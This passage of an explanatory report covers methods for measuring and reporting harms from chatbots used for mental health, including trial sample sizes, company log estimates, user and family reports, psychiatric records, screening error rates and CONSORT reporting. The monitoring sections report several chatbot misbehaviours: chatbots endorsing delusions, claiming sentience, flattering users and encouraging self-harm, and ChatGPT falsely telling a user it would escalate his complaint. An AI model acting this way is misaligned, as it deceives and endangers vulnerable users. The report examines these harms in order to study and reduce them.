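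By a simple count of people, the PEPS group had 1.52 times the control group's risk (margin of error 1.09 to 2.12), a difference that chance would rarely produce. But the researchers followed the PEPS group for longer in total, with 203 person-years (one person followed for one year) compared with 178 for the controls. There were 0.58 events per person-year with PEPS and 0.43 without, a ratio of 1.35. After adjustment for sex and treatment centre, the ratio fell to 1.24 (margin of error 0.93 to 1.64).

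McMurran and colleagues reasonably call this inconclusive, because the rate could have been slightly lower with PEPS or more than 60% higher. It would be wrong to summarize this as "no difference in adverse events", as readers often do with results that are not statistically significant.

Unequal detection plausibly explains at least part of the gap. Staff asked about adverse events at every contact, and people in PEPS had more contacts. Those people may also have felt freer to admit to self-harm, and their clinicians may have been more likely to tell the research therapists about it. McMurran and colleagues add that PEPS may have encouraged people to seek help, in which case some of the hospital stays might have been a good sign.

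The trial's data on health-service use allow a partial check. Research assistants searched both groups' medical records after the final assessment, so the data depended less on what participants told their therapists.

| People admitted to hospital | PEPS | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse-event reports | 51 of 154 (33%) | 33 of 152 (22%) |
| Medical records | 34 of 140 (24%) | 26 of 126 (21%) |

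The gap between the groups shrinks from 11 percentage points to about four, as expected if staff had simply heard about more admissions in the PEPS group. But the records clearly missed some people, and they still show more total admissions with PEPS (83 compared with 48).

McMurran and colleagues conclude that any harm most likely came from leaving people without support when the short course ended, rather than from PEPS itself. Participants complained about the lack of follow-up, and some said that a crisis was the only way to get help. But the trial didn't test this explanation, because nobody compared people who had aftercare with people who did not. The dates of the events would have helped, since harm caused by the ending should appear after the last session. The distinction may not matter much to patients, because the abrupt ending was part of the treatment they received.

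The trial also found no benefit. After 72 weeks, social functioning was about the same in both groups, so even a modest chance of harm was a good reason not to offer PEPS on its own. Participants nevertheless valued the individual sessions and found the problem-solving method helpful.

National hospital and death records could have answered much of the question about detection, because hospitals record admissions the same way for everyone. The team had not asked participants for access to these records at the start, and found it hard to get permission later. According to the Health Research Authority's *PEPS Data Linkage Study*, an ethics committee approved a plan in November 2015 to use them to compare admissions, emergency visits and deaths. An AI company running a trial can avoid this problem by adding a question about access to records to its consent form.

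### Harms too rare for a trial to find

Although adverse events were common in the PEPS trial, 306 people were still too few for a clear answer. The harms people fear most from chatbots, such as suicide or a first psychotic episode, are much rarer.

A trial that finds no cases can't show that the risk is zero. If a product seriously harms 3% of its users, the chance that 100 users are all unharmed is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. Zero events in 100 users is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of users gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. The Woebot trial reported no serious adverse events, but only about 80 people used the generative version, so the true rate could have been almost 4%.

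Comparing two groups takes far more people, because some events will happen without the product. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people attempt suicide over the course of a study and that a chatbot doubles the rate to 2 in 1,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is:

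(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.001 and 0.002 takes about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all, which is nearly 90 times the size of the Limbic Care trial. The table gives the numbers needed to detect a doubling of other rates.

| Rate without the product | Rate with it | People needed per group | Expected cases in the two groups |
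|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | About 430 | 22 and 43 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

In every row, a team needs roughly 70 cases in total to detect a doubling, so the rarer the harm, the more people it has to enrol. An ordinary large trial can therefore test whether a chatbot doubles the rate of deterioration, but not whether it doubles the rate of suicide attempts. Most chatbot trials also exclude people at risk of suicide, which makes attempts even rarer among participants.

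Researchers can combine small trials if everyone defines and counts events the same way. They should publish the number of cases and participants in each group, even when there were no cases. Trials with no cases in either group can't contribute to a risk ratio, and Hoppen and colleagues had to leave them out of theirs. Such trials can still help estimate the difference in risk, since they show that the event was uncommon in both groups.

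Another option is to measure a more common problem that often precedes the rare harm, such as suicidal thoughts before a suicide attempt. This makes a trial feasible, but a product could affect thoughts and attempts differently, so a good result for suicidal thoughts would not rule out an increase in attempts.

A harm that is too rare for a trial to detect can still affect many people once a product is popular. If a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of its users, a trial with 100 users has about a 90% chance of finding no cases. Among ten million users, the same chatbot would seriously harm 10,000.

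## Collecting harms after a product is released

When a harm is too rare for a trial to detect, researchers have to look for it among the product's users, which is called post-release monitoring. Ordinary users have no scores from before they started using the product and no control group, so researchers have to rely on sources such as stored conversations, complaints, relatives' accounts and notes in medical records.

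### Company estimates from conversation logs

OpenAI's investigators used to search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI stored the conversations but did not count the ones that suggested harm.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column below shows these estimates applied to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number that *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites for that year.

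| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and used an automated system to find matching conversations. The announcement does not include the system's error rates. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement have a large effect.

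The rows cannot be added together because one person can show several signs. The weekly figures also do not give a yearly total. If 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the total for the year could be from 560,000, if they are the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people each week.

By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the 2025 rate, about 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the model and its users have changed since 2025, so the 1.5 million figure is only a guess.

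OpenAI also estimated that an update to the model had cut undesired replies in these conversations by 65 to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller improvement of 39 to 52%, and they agreed with each other about 71 to 77% of the time. These figures count undesired replies, so they give good reason to prefer the new model but don't show whether fewer users got worse.

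Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users spend over three straight hours with ChatGPT. That could still be almost 20,000 in every million teenage users, and the figure doesn't measure their sleep, friendships or mood.

Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the researchers were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

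These are shares of conversations, so someone who had 50 troubling conversations would count 50 times. They also measure the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user later believed or did. Some conversations did show that users had acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, or that they regretted sending personal messages it had written for them.

Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm. A company that looked for harm only in badly rated conversations would therefore miss many of these.

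OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures cannot show which chatbot is safer because the companies counted different things in different units. In a 2026 study of public collections of chatbot conversations, summarised by Epocrates, researchers call for standardised reporting so that outsiders can compare products and follow changes over time.

### Why a rate from logs cannot show cause

People had psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and someone may open ChatGPT because they are already in crisis. OpenAI's 0.15% figure could come from a chatbot that makes people suicidal, one that comforts people who already were, or one that does both.

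Comparing the figure with a survey of the general population would not settle the question, because ChatGPT's users differ from other people in age and in many other ways, and many suicidal users never mention their thoughts to it. A lower rate in the logs than in the survey would not show that ChatGPT protects anyone.

A rise over time is also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations with Claude on which users had left feedback, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The model may have become worse, different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters.

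A company can judge much better whether an update causes harm if it releases the update in stages and chooses at random which users get it first, because the remaining users serve as a control group. It should not rely on automated flags to compare the groups. A warmer model may encourage people to talk about suicidal thoughts they already had, which would produce more flags without harming anyone. To avoid this unequal detection, the company should send both groups the same questionnaire.

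### Reports from users and families

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who believe that a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. From August 2025 to February 2026, it collected accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from the users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled their disagreements.

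The raters judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports (55%). In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the delusions. Social isolation appeared in 57% of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. Four reports described a death by suicide.

These reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because that requires knowing how many people were harmed and how many used the product. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 126 reports, and Morrin and colleagues put its users at 900 million a week. Dividing the reports by the users gives about one in seven million. That figure is meaningless because most people harmed by a chatbot have probably never heard of the form, and nobody knows what fraction of the people harmed these reports cover.

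Percentages within the reports can mislead too. Someone who had a dramatic delusion may be more likely to look for a support group than someone who lost an hour's sleep every night, so the 55% can't be taken as the share of all chatbot harm that involves delusions.

The form also affected the results. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of the users' own reports but only 9% of the others. The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the combined figure of 32% is almost certainly too low.

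Relatives and friends mentioned some problems far more often than users did, with a gap of 54 percentage points for isolation and 38 for loss of insight (no longer recognising that one is ill). Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may not recognise it, or that relatives tend to report the most severe cases. Either explanation is a reason to collect reports from relatives as well as users.

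Most of the 86 reports with a start date for the harm put it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released its sycophantic update that April and also let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, but that rising use could explain the pattern too. The form opened in August 2025, and people are probably more likely to report recent harms, so we would expect a cluster around that time anyway.

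Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection", meaning that the findings give reasons to investigate. The reports are valuable for that purpose. For example, a belief that the AI was conscious appeared in 46% of the reports with delusions. A developer could add a question about this belief to its next survey without knowing how common the belief is among all users.

Companies also hear from users directly. OpenAI's executives were getting emails about strange, revelatory conversations in March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website. Complaints can therefore give an early warning, but they come only from people who realise something is wrong and find somewhere to write.

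Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral with ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reports. When he tried to complain through the chatbot, it told him that it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI's staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full chats, says it could not do this. Brooks also contacted OpenAI's human support team several times, but Futurism describes the response as "the opposite of helpful".

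A count of the complaints OpenAI received would not have included the one Brooks thought he had made through the chatbot. Chatbots should either be able to pass on users' reports or tell users plainly that they can't.

### Donated conversations

Reports like these depend on memory, while chat logs contain the exact words exchanged. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

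The team drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots say, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a language model apply them to every message. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5%.

The researchers themselves checked every message the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot is capable of such harmful replies, but not that real people in distress received them, as happened here.

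All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking because the team excluded logs without such signs. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how often chatbot users become deluded. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, so the same people may also appear among the 185 reports, and the two studies are not fully independent.

The study also has no comparison group. For example, conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or the most devoted users may be the ones who talk that way. Applying the same codes to logs from similar people who weren't harmed would show which chatbot behaviors are more common in cases of harm.

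### Psychiatric records

One advantage of medical records over volunteered reports is that a clinician has assessed the patient. In the Danish study of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, researchers searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found these words in the notes of 126 patients and judged that 38 had possibly come to harm. The notes of 32 patients described uses that seemed good for their mental health.

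Thirty-eight out of 54,000 psychiatric patients over nearly three years is 0.07%. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is the same only by coincidence, because it is a share of ChatGPT users in a single week.

The 0.07% is not a rate of harm among chatbot users either, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that few estimates exist of such use among patients. Clinicians had not asked everyone about chatbots, so the records mainly contain what patients happened to mention and staff chose to record. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, says that mentions of harmful use increased partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots, and that far more cases have probably gone undetected.

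A similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. A simple keyword search would have counted all 73, but in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis" and 17 had used AI in a neutral way. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had ever talked to a chatbot.

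Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 60.7% were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other groups. The Vanderbilt team sees this as a sign that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable. Another possible explanation is that clinicians take a fuller history from new patients and so are more likely to hear about the chatbot.

The raters most often concluded that AI had amplified an existing problem, but they could not know how those patients would have fared without AI. When a delusion grows during weeks of chatting, the chatbot may be making it worse, or the person may be chatting more because the delusion is growing.

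Clinicians could make these records much more useful by asking every patient about chatbots. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends asking which models patients use, how often and why, and how this use affects their work and relationships. If staff recorded the answers even when nothing was wrong, researchers could compare patients who use chatbots with those who don't.

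*The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients mention a chatbot but not what they told it. The University of California, San Francisco's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans by researchers there and at Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison could show whether worrying conversations came before or after the symptoms. The order would not prove the cause, but it could rule out the chatbot as the origin of an illness that began earlier.

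### How often an automatic screen is right

Nobody can read every conversation with a popular chatbot, so companies use software to pick out users who may be in danger. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is in danger, and that the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These are the results for a million users.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
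| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,899 flags, 900 are right, or about 47%. The screen wrongly flags only 0.1% of safe users, but there are 999 safe users for every user in danger. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe users, only about 8% of its flags would be right.

This matters for published estimates as well as for individual users. A company that simply reported the share of users flagged would say 0.19%, nearly double the true 0.1%. If it knows how often the screen makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the figure:

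true share = (share flagged − share of safe users flagged) ÷ (share of endangered users flagged − share of safe users flagged)

In this example, the corrected estimate is (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can distort the result. If the screen flagged 0.15% of safe users while the company believed it flagged 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.16%, more than 50% above the true rate. So OpenAI's warning about small differences in measurement is well founded, and any company that publishes such estimates should publish the error rates too.

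Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that their model had flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%), but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%). The messages came from people who had already reported harm. Such thoughts are probably less common among ordinary users, so a smaller share of the model's flags would be correct for them.

Some flags are not meant to identify people in danger. Anthropic runs a screen on Claude conversations that also picks up fictional stories about suicide, and responds by showing a banner with helpline details. Such a broad screen is sensible when the only result is a banner, but the number of banners shown would be a poor estimate of how many users are suicidal.

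### A workable combination

Each of these sources misses people that another could find. A company with a million weekly users could combine them as follows.

| Part | What the company does | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened logs | Scans conversations and offers help automatically | Crises that users write about | Harm that users don't mention |
| Human review | Has trained staff read a random sample | Measuring the screen's mistakes | Harm outside the conversations |
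| Follow-up survey | Sends set questions to a random sample of current and former users | Common harms, such as lost sleep | Rare harms and people who don't reply |
| Open reporting channel | Takes reports from users, relatives and clinicians | Severe harms and new kinds of harm | People who don't report, so it gives no rate |
| Outside research | Lets independent teams study the data | Questions the company would not ask | Whatever the company did not collect |

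The reviewers don't have to read everything. In the example above, checking a random sample of 1,000 flags would give the share of flags that are correct to within about three percentage points. Finding the people the screen misses is harder, because only about one unflagged user in 10,000 is in danger. Reviewers should therefore read mostly conversations that nearly triggered a flag, plus a smaller random sample of the rest.

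Reviewers cannot read every flag once a service becomes large. A service with a billion weekly users and the same screen would produce 1.9 million flags a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 4,000 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the team that reviews ChatGPT messages as "tiny" and unable to keep up.

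A follow-up survey can cover sleep, friendships and daily life, which logs leave out. If 2,000 people respond and 5% report a particular harm, the margin of error is about one percentage point. A harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 would appear in only about two of those responses, so the survey cannot replace the screen. The company should send it to flagged and unflagged users, and to people who have stopped using the product. Anthropic has interviewed 81,000 Claude users with an automated tool, so large surveys are feasible. However, people who agree to an interview may be happier with the product than those who don't.

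Anyone who reports harm through the open channel should get a reply from a person, with a reference number so that the company can add later information to the same case. The channel matters most after a death, because a user who has died looks the same in the logs as one who has lost interest. Unless relatives, a doctor or a court tells the company, it may count the death as a cancelled account.

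Someone also needs the authority to act on the findings. After the 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long ChatGPT sessions to take a break. According to the article on the MIT Media Lab's website, some staff thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea was shelved until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Their criticism was reasonable, but a reminder to take a break is easy to add and easy to withdraw, so it should not need strong proof. A company can avoid such delays by deciding in advance how much evidence each kind of action requires.

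### Access for outside researchers

Companies hold nearly all the logs, so they also decide what anyone can use those logs to study. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure archives. The data would include borderline cases, which might reveal early warning signs.

In 2026 Anthropic tried a more limited form of access. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and totals. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude. Otherwise, the teams were free to publish their findings, even if they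 embarrassed the company.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a privacy test in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results, without success. Anthropic withheld or edited less than 5% of the material in each study, mostly because that material described how people had got around Claude's safeguards.

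This kind of access has a serious weakness for research on harm. Nobody can read the conversations, so it is hard to tell when Claude has misjudged them. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. The appendix warns against using the resulting open-ended categories to make strong claims about how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed answers for that purpose.

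Each team also received a separate random sample of conversations, which protects privacy but prevents researchers from following one person over several months. The pilot was slow and expensive, and Anthropic chose three groups it already had relationships with. Its program is good for studying broad patterns of use. To find out whether users got worse, a few approved researchers would need closer access to the logs of consenting users, on secure computers, along with their survey answers or medical records.

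### Privacy and detection

Detecting harm more reliably usually means intruding more on users' privacy. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users may drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. A screen that checks one message at a time can miss this. To catch it, a company has to compare what a user writes with what they wrote weeks earlier, which creates a record of their mental state.

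OpenAI has begun to do something like this with short "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about a user's earlier signs of risk. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is fairly good. But a false note that someone is suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats them in later conversations.

The more intrusive the response to a flag, the surer the company should be before it acts. Showing a helpline number to the 999 people wrongly flagged in the example would do them little harm. Letting a stranger read their conversations would take away some of their privacy for no benefit, and an unnecessary police visit could be frightening or dangerous.

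Existing policies partly follow this principle. OpenAI said in a 2025 statement that human reviewers look at conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and may contact the police if the threat is imminent. At that time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI also says it may notify a teenager's parents when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm.

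If people believe that monitoring could bring the police to their home, some will stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, and neither the chatbot nor the company will be able to detect that they need help. Users should therefore be able to find out, before they confide in a product, who may read their conversations and what could happen as a result.

Reviewing conversations to measure harm requires less intrusion than reviewing them to rescue someone. For measurement, staff can read a random sample with names removed, and the company can delete the copies afterwards. If a reviewer finds someone who seems to be in immediate danger, the company could let a separate, specially trained team restore that person's name, under written rules and with a record of each instance.

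## Reporting harms in a published trial

A trial team can ask every participant about harm, record the answers carefully and still leave most of them out of its article. If the trial's results also appear in a public registry, outsiders can compare the two and measure how much the article omitted.

### Events missing from the MDMA articles

Colcott and colleagues, in *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*, compared published articles on this treatment with the results on ClinicalTrials.gov. In the five studies for which they could compare non-serious adverse events, the registry listed 1,487 and the articles 661, so 56% were missing from the articles. In the eight studies for which they could compare serious adverse events, the registry listed 13 and the articles nine. The four missing events were a cancer that had spread to the central nervous system, a broken collarbone, a fainting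 episode and an instance of suicidal behaviour, all among people in MDMA groups.

Most of the missing non-serious events came from the two largest trials, whose articles listed only events that differed at least twofold between the MDMA and placebo groups. Suppose 30 of 50 people given a drug have headaches, compared with 16 of 50 given a placebo. The gap is 28 percentage points, but the ratio is only 1.9, so an article following this rule would leave out headaches.

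The articles on two smaller trials reported "no drug-related serious adverse events" and did not otherwise report adverse events systematically. The cancer and the broken collarbone may well have been unrelated to MDMA, but fainting and suicidal behaviour are harder to dismiss. Colcott and colleagues want researchers to publish when such events happened and why they judged them unrelated.

The comparison is limited to a few studies, partly because two had no registry entry and partly because articles and the registry often counted events differently. Some of the earlier trials, for example, listed expected reactions such as jaw clenching separately from other adverse events. Two trials account for most of the gap, so 56% is not a typical rate of loss. The registry was probably incomplete too, since Lykos had not recorded the pleasant effects that the FDA wanted to see.

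Four events are also too few to show that anyone favoured MDMA. In the eight randomised trials in the review, 172 of 298 people were in MDMA groups, so four events assigned to people at random would all fall in those groups about one time in nine. But the researchers had these events on file, and people who read only the articles would not have known about them.

### What a complete account contains

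*CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed guidance and replaces the 2004 recommendations. Thirteen of its 17 items are revised from the general CONSORT checklist for trial reports, mostly by adding the words "benefits and harms". Three are new and one is unchanged. The table gives the main points in plain language.

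| Part of the account | What the authors should state |
|---|---|
| Definitions | What counted as each event, and which events the team had listed before the trial |
| Collection | Whether staff asked everyone or waited for reports, what they asked, how often and until when |
| People covered | How many people in each group the harm figures include, and why others are missing |
| Numbers | How many people had each event, and how many events there were, in each group |
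| Severity | How the team graded it, who did the grading and whether they knew the person's group |
| Cause | Every event, whatever its judged cause, and who judged the cause and how |
| Withdrawals | How many people left each group because of harm, and when |
| Comparison | The absolute and relative difference between the groups, with margins of error |
| No events | An explicit zero for each harm the team looked for and did not find |
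| Omissions | What the article leaves out, why, and where readers can find it |

When a trial checks for harms matters because some take time to appear. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause a dangerous reaction 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial that looked for this reaction only on days 1 to 5 after surgery, and a later review had to exclude that trial. A two-week chatbot trial would likewise miss emotional dependence that develops later.

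Authors should report both the number of people affected and the number of events, because one person can have many events. In the Limbic Care trial by McFadyen and colleagues, the 190 events in the app group came from about 119 of 322 people. If an article counted people in one group and events in the other, readers could not meaningfully compare the groups.

Relative and absolute differences can also leave very different impressions. Junqueira and colleagues give the example of a diabetes drug trial in which 31 of 4,717 people on the drug had severe low blood sugar, compared with 55 of 4,715 on placebo. The risk was 44% lower with the drug, or about five fewer people in every 1,000.

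Most trial reports are weakest on how they judged whether the treatment caused a harm. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 184 drug trials in leading journals, 89% of which did not report who decided whether the drug had caused the adverse events. The experts surveyed by Junqueira and colleagues did not agree to make the method of judging cause a separate reporting item. Under the guidance, though, authors who sort events by cause should explain how they did it and also publish the events they judged unrelated.

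Junqueira and colleagues advise against the word "safe", which can suggest that a treatment causes no harm, and against "side effect", which patients on the project felt downplayed harm. They also advise against thresholds such as "events in at least 5% of participants". Broad categories also need care, because "mood problems" in a chatbot trial could cover both a bad afternoon and a plan for suicide.

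Some trials have a run-in period, during which everyone tries the treatment before the researchers assign people to groups. If a chatbot upsets 20 people during the run-in and they drop out, the main trial will include only people who tolerated the chatbot. The article should report those 20 as well.

Published trials fall well short of this standard. Colcott and colleagues scored the eight randomised MDMA trials against the 17 items, and the median trial met half of the items that applied to it. Seven of the eight abstracts covered harms adequately, but none of the articles adequately reported the size and precision of the differences in harm, and only one explained what it had left out.

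After the 2004 recommendations, half of the recommended items still appeared in no more than half of the trials. One reason may be that over 500 journals endorse the main CONSORT checklist, but few endorse its extensions. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds several harm items to the main checklist. Under the 2010 version, authors were to report "all important harms", which let them decide what was important. Under the new version, they should report all harms and explain how they defined and assessed them. They should still use the 2022 guidance for the details.

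### Phrases that leave questions open

"No serious adverse events were attributable to the chatbot" can be true of a trial in which several people nearly died. Suppose five chatbot users and one person in the control group take overdoses, and a clinician employed by the company blames each overdose on the person's circumstances. The statement would be accurate, but a reader would need answers to these questions:

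- How many serious adverse events were there in each group, whatever the cause?
- Who judged the cause, and did they know the person's group or work for the developer?
- Did staff ask everyone about serious events, or rely on people in hospital to get in touch?
- How long after the last session did they keep looking?
- How many events were distressing but not serious in the technical sense?

Im and Woo similarly state that none of the studies they reviewed reported serious adverse events directly attributable to chatbot use. But their own table lists safety as "not reported" for nearly all of those studies, so the statement would be true even if nobody had checked for adverse events.

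Other common phrases have the same weakness.

| Phrase | What a reader still needs to know |
|---|---|
| "No adverse events were reported" | Did anyone ask? What would have counted? |
| "The chatbot was safe and well tolerated" | For whom, for how long and compared with what? How many people stopped using it? |
| "Adverse events did not differ significantly" | How many were there in each group? Was the trial large enough to detect a doubling? |
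| "Events affecting at least 5% of users are shown" | What were the rarer events? Did the authors choose 5% before they saw the results? |
| "Some participants withdrew for personal reasons" | How many in each group? Did anyone ask whether they felt worse? |
| "Users at risk were directed to crisis services" | How many were there, and what happened to them? |

Authors may simply be using such phrases to save space, or because they are common in their field. Readers can send the authors the questions above, and a journal's reviewers can require answers before publication.

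### One invented trial, reported in two ways

This table shows an invented twelve-week trial of 400 adults with depression. Half get a therapy chatbot, and the rest only complete assessments. Everyone is asked the same questions on the same dates. "Severe" means the event kept the person from normal activities for at least a day.

| Event | How the team found it | Chatbot group | Control group | Difference in percentage points (margin of error) |
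|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | Weekly question | 88 of 200 people (151 events) | 80 of 200 people (118 events) | 4 (−6 to 14) |
| Severe adverse event | Weekly question | 20 of 200 | 13 of 200 | 3.5 (−2 to 9) |
| Serious adverse event, any cause | Weekly question and hospital records | 7 of 200 (8 events) | 2 of 200 (2 events) | 2.5 (−0.4 to 5.4) |
| Death | Public records | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 |
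| Deterioration in depression | Final questionnaire | 16 of 160 | 14 of 180 | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| Lost sleep | Final questionnaire | 32 of 160 | 18 of 180 | 10 (2 to 18) |
| Left because of an adverse event | Call to everyone who left | 9 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 3.5 (0.3 to 6.7) |
| Left for another or unknown reason | Call to everyone who left | 31 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 6.5 (0.1 to 12.9) |

Four of the seven people with serious events in the chatbot group had taken overdoses, compared with one of the two in the control group. An independent doctor who did not know which group each person was in judged that three of the chatbot group's overdoses were possibly related to the trial treatment, and that none of the serious events were definitely related.

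A careless summary might read:

> The chatbot was safe and well tolerated. Rates of adverse events were similar in the two groups (44% and 40%), and no serious adverse event was definitely related to the chatbot.

A fair summary of the same data might read:

Seven of 200 people in the chatbot group had a serious adverse event (four were overdoses), compared with two of 200 controls (one was an overdose). The difference in serious events may be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a large increase in risk. Chatbot users more often lost sleep (20% compared with 10%) or left the trial because of an adverse event (nine people compared with two). Final answers are missing for 20% of the chatbot group and 10% of controls, so these figures may understate harm among chatbot users.

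Both percentages in the careless summary are correct, but the summary uses the widest category, in which colds and family quarrels outnumber all other events, and reports the judged cause without the number of events.

The risk of a serious event was 3.5 times as high in the chatbot group, but the margin of error runs from 0.7 to nearly 17, so the true risk could even be somewhat lower with the chatbot. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot causes overdoses. The evidence on sleep is stronger. If the chatbot had no effect, a gap in sleep between the groups as large as the one observed would arise about one time in 100, though the team compared several outcomes, which made it more likely that one would stand out by chance.

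Authors concerned about space in the abstract can shorten this to "Serious adverse events: 7 of 200 with the chatbot, 2 of 200 without; lost sleep: 20% and 10%," which is shorter than the careless summary.

### What chatbot trials should add

No single checklist covers a chatbot trial. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) provides a checklist of 12 items and 39 parts for studies in which researchers put health questions to a chatbot and grade its answers. The collaborative found 137 such studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release, and fewer than 40% of them gave basic details such as the date of the questions. CHART was not designed for randomised trials or for studies that follow patients over time. The collaborative advises researchers to use it together with a guideline such as CONSORT until extensions for those designs appear.

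Two other sources can fill some of the gaps. *Conversational Agents to Support Pain Management* recommends CONSORT-AI, the 2020 CONSORT extension for trials of artificial intelligence. *Persuasive chatbot-based interventions for depression* proposes a list of what to report for this kind of product, including technical data.

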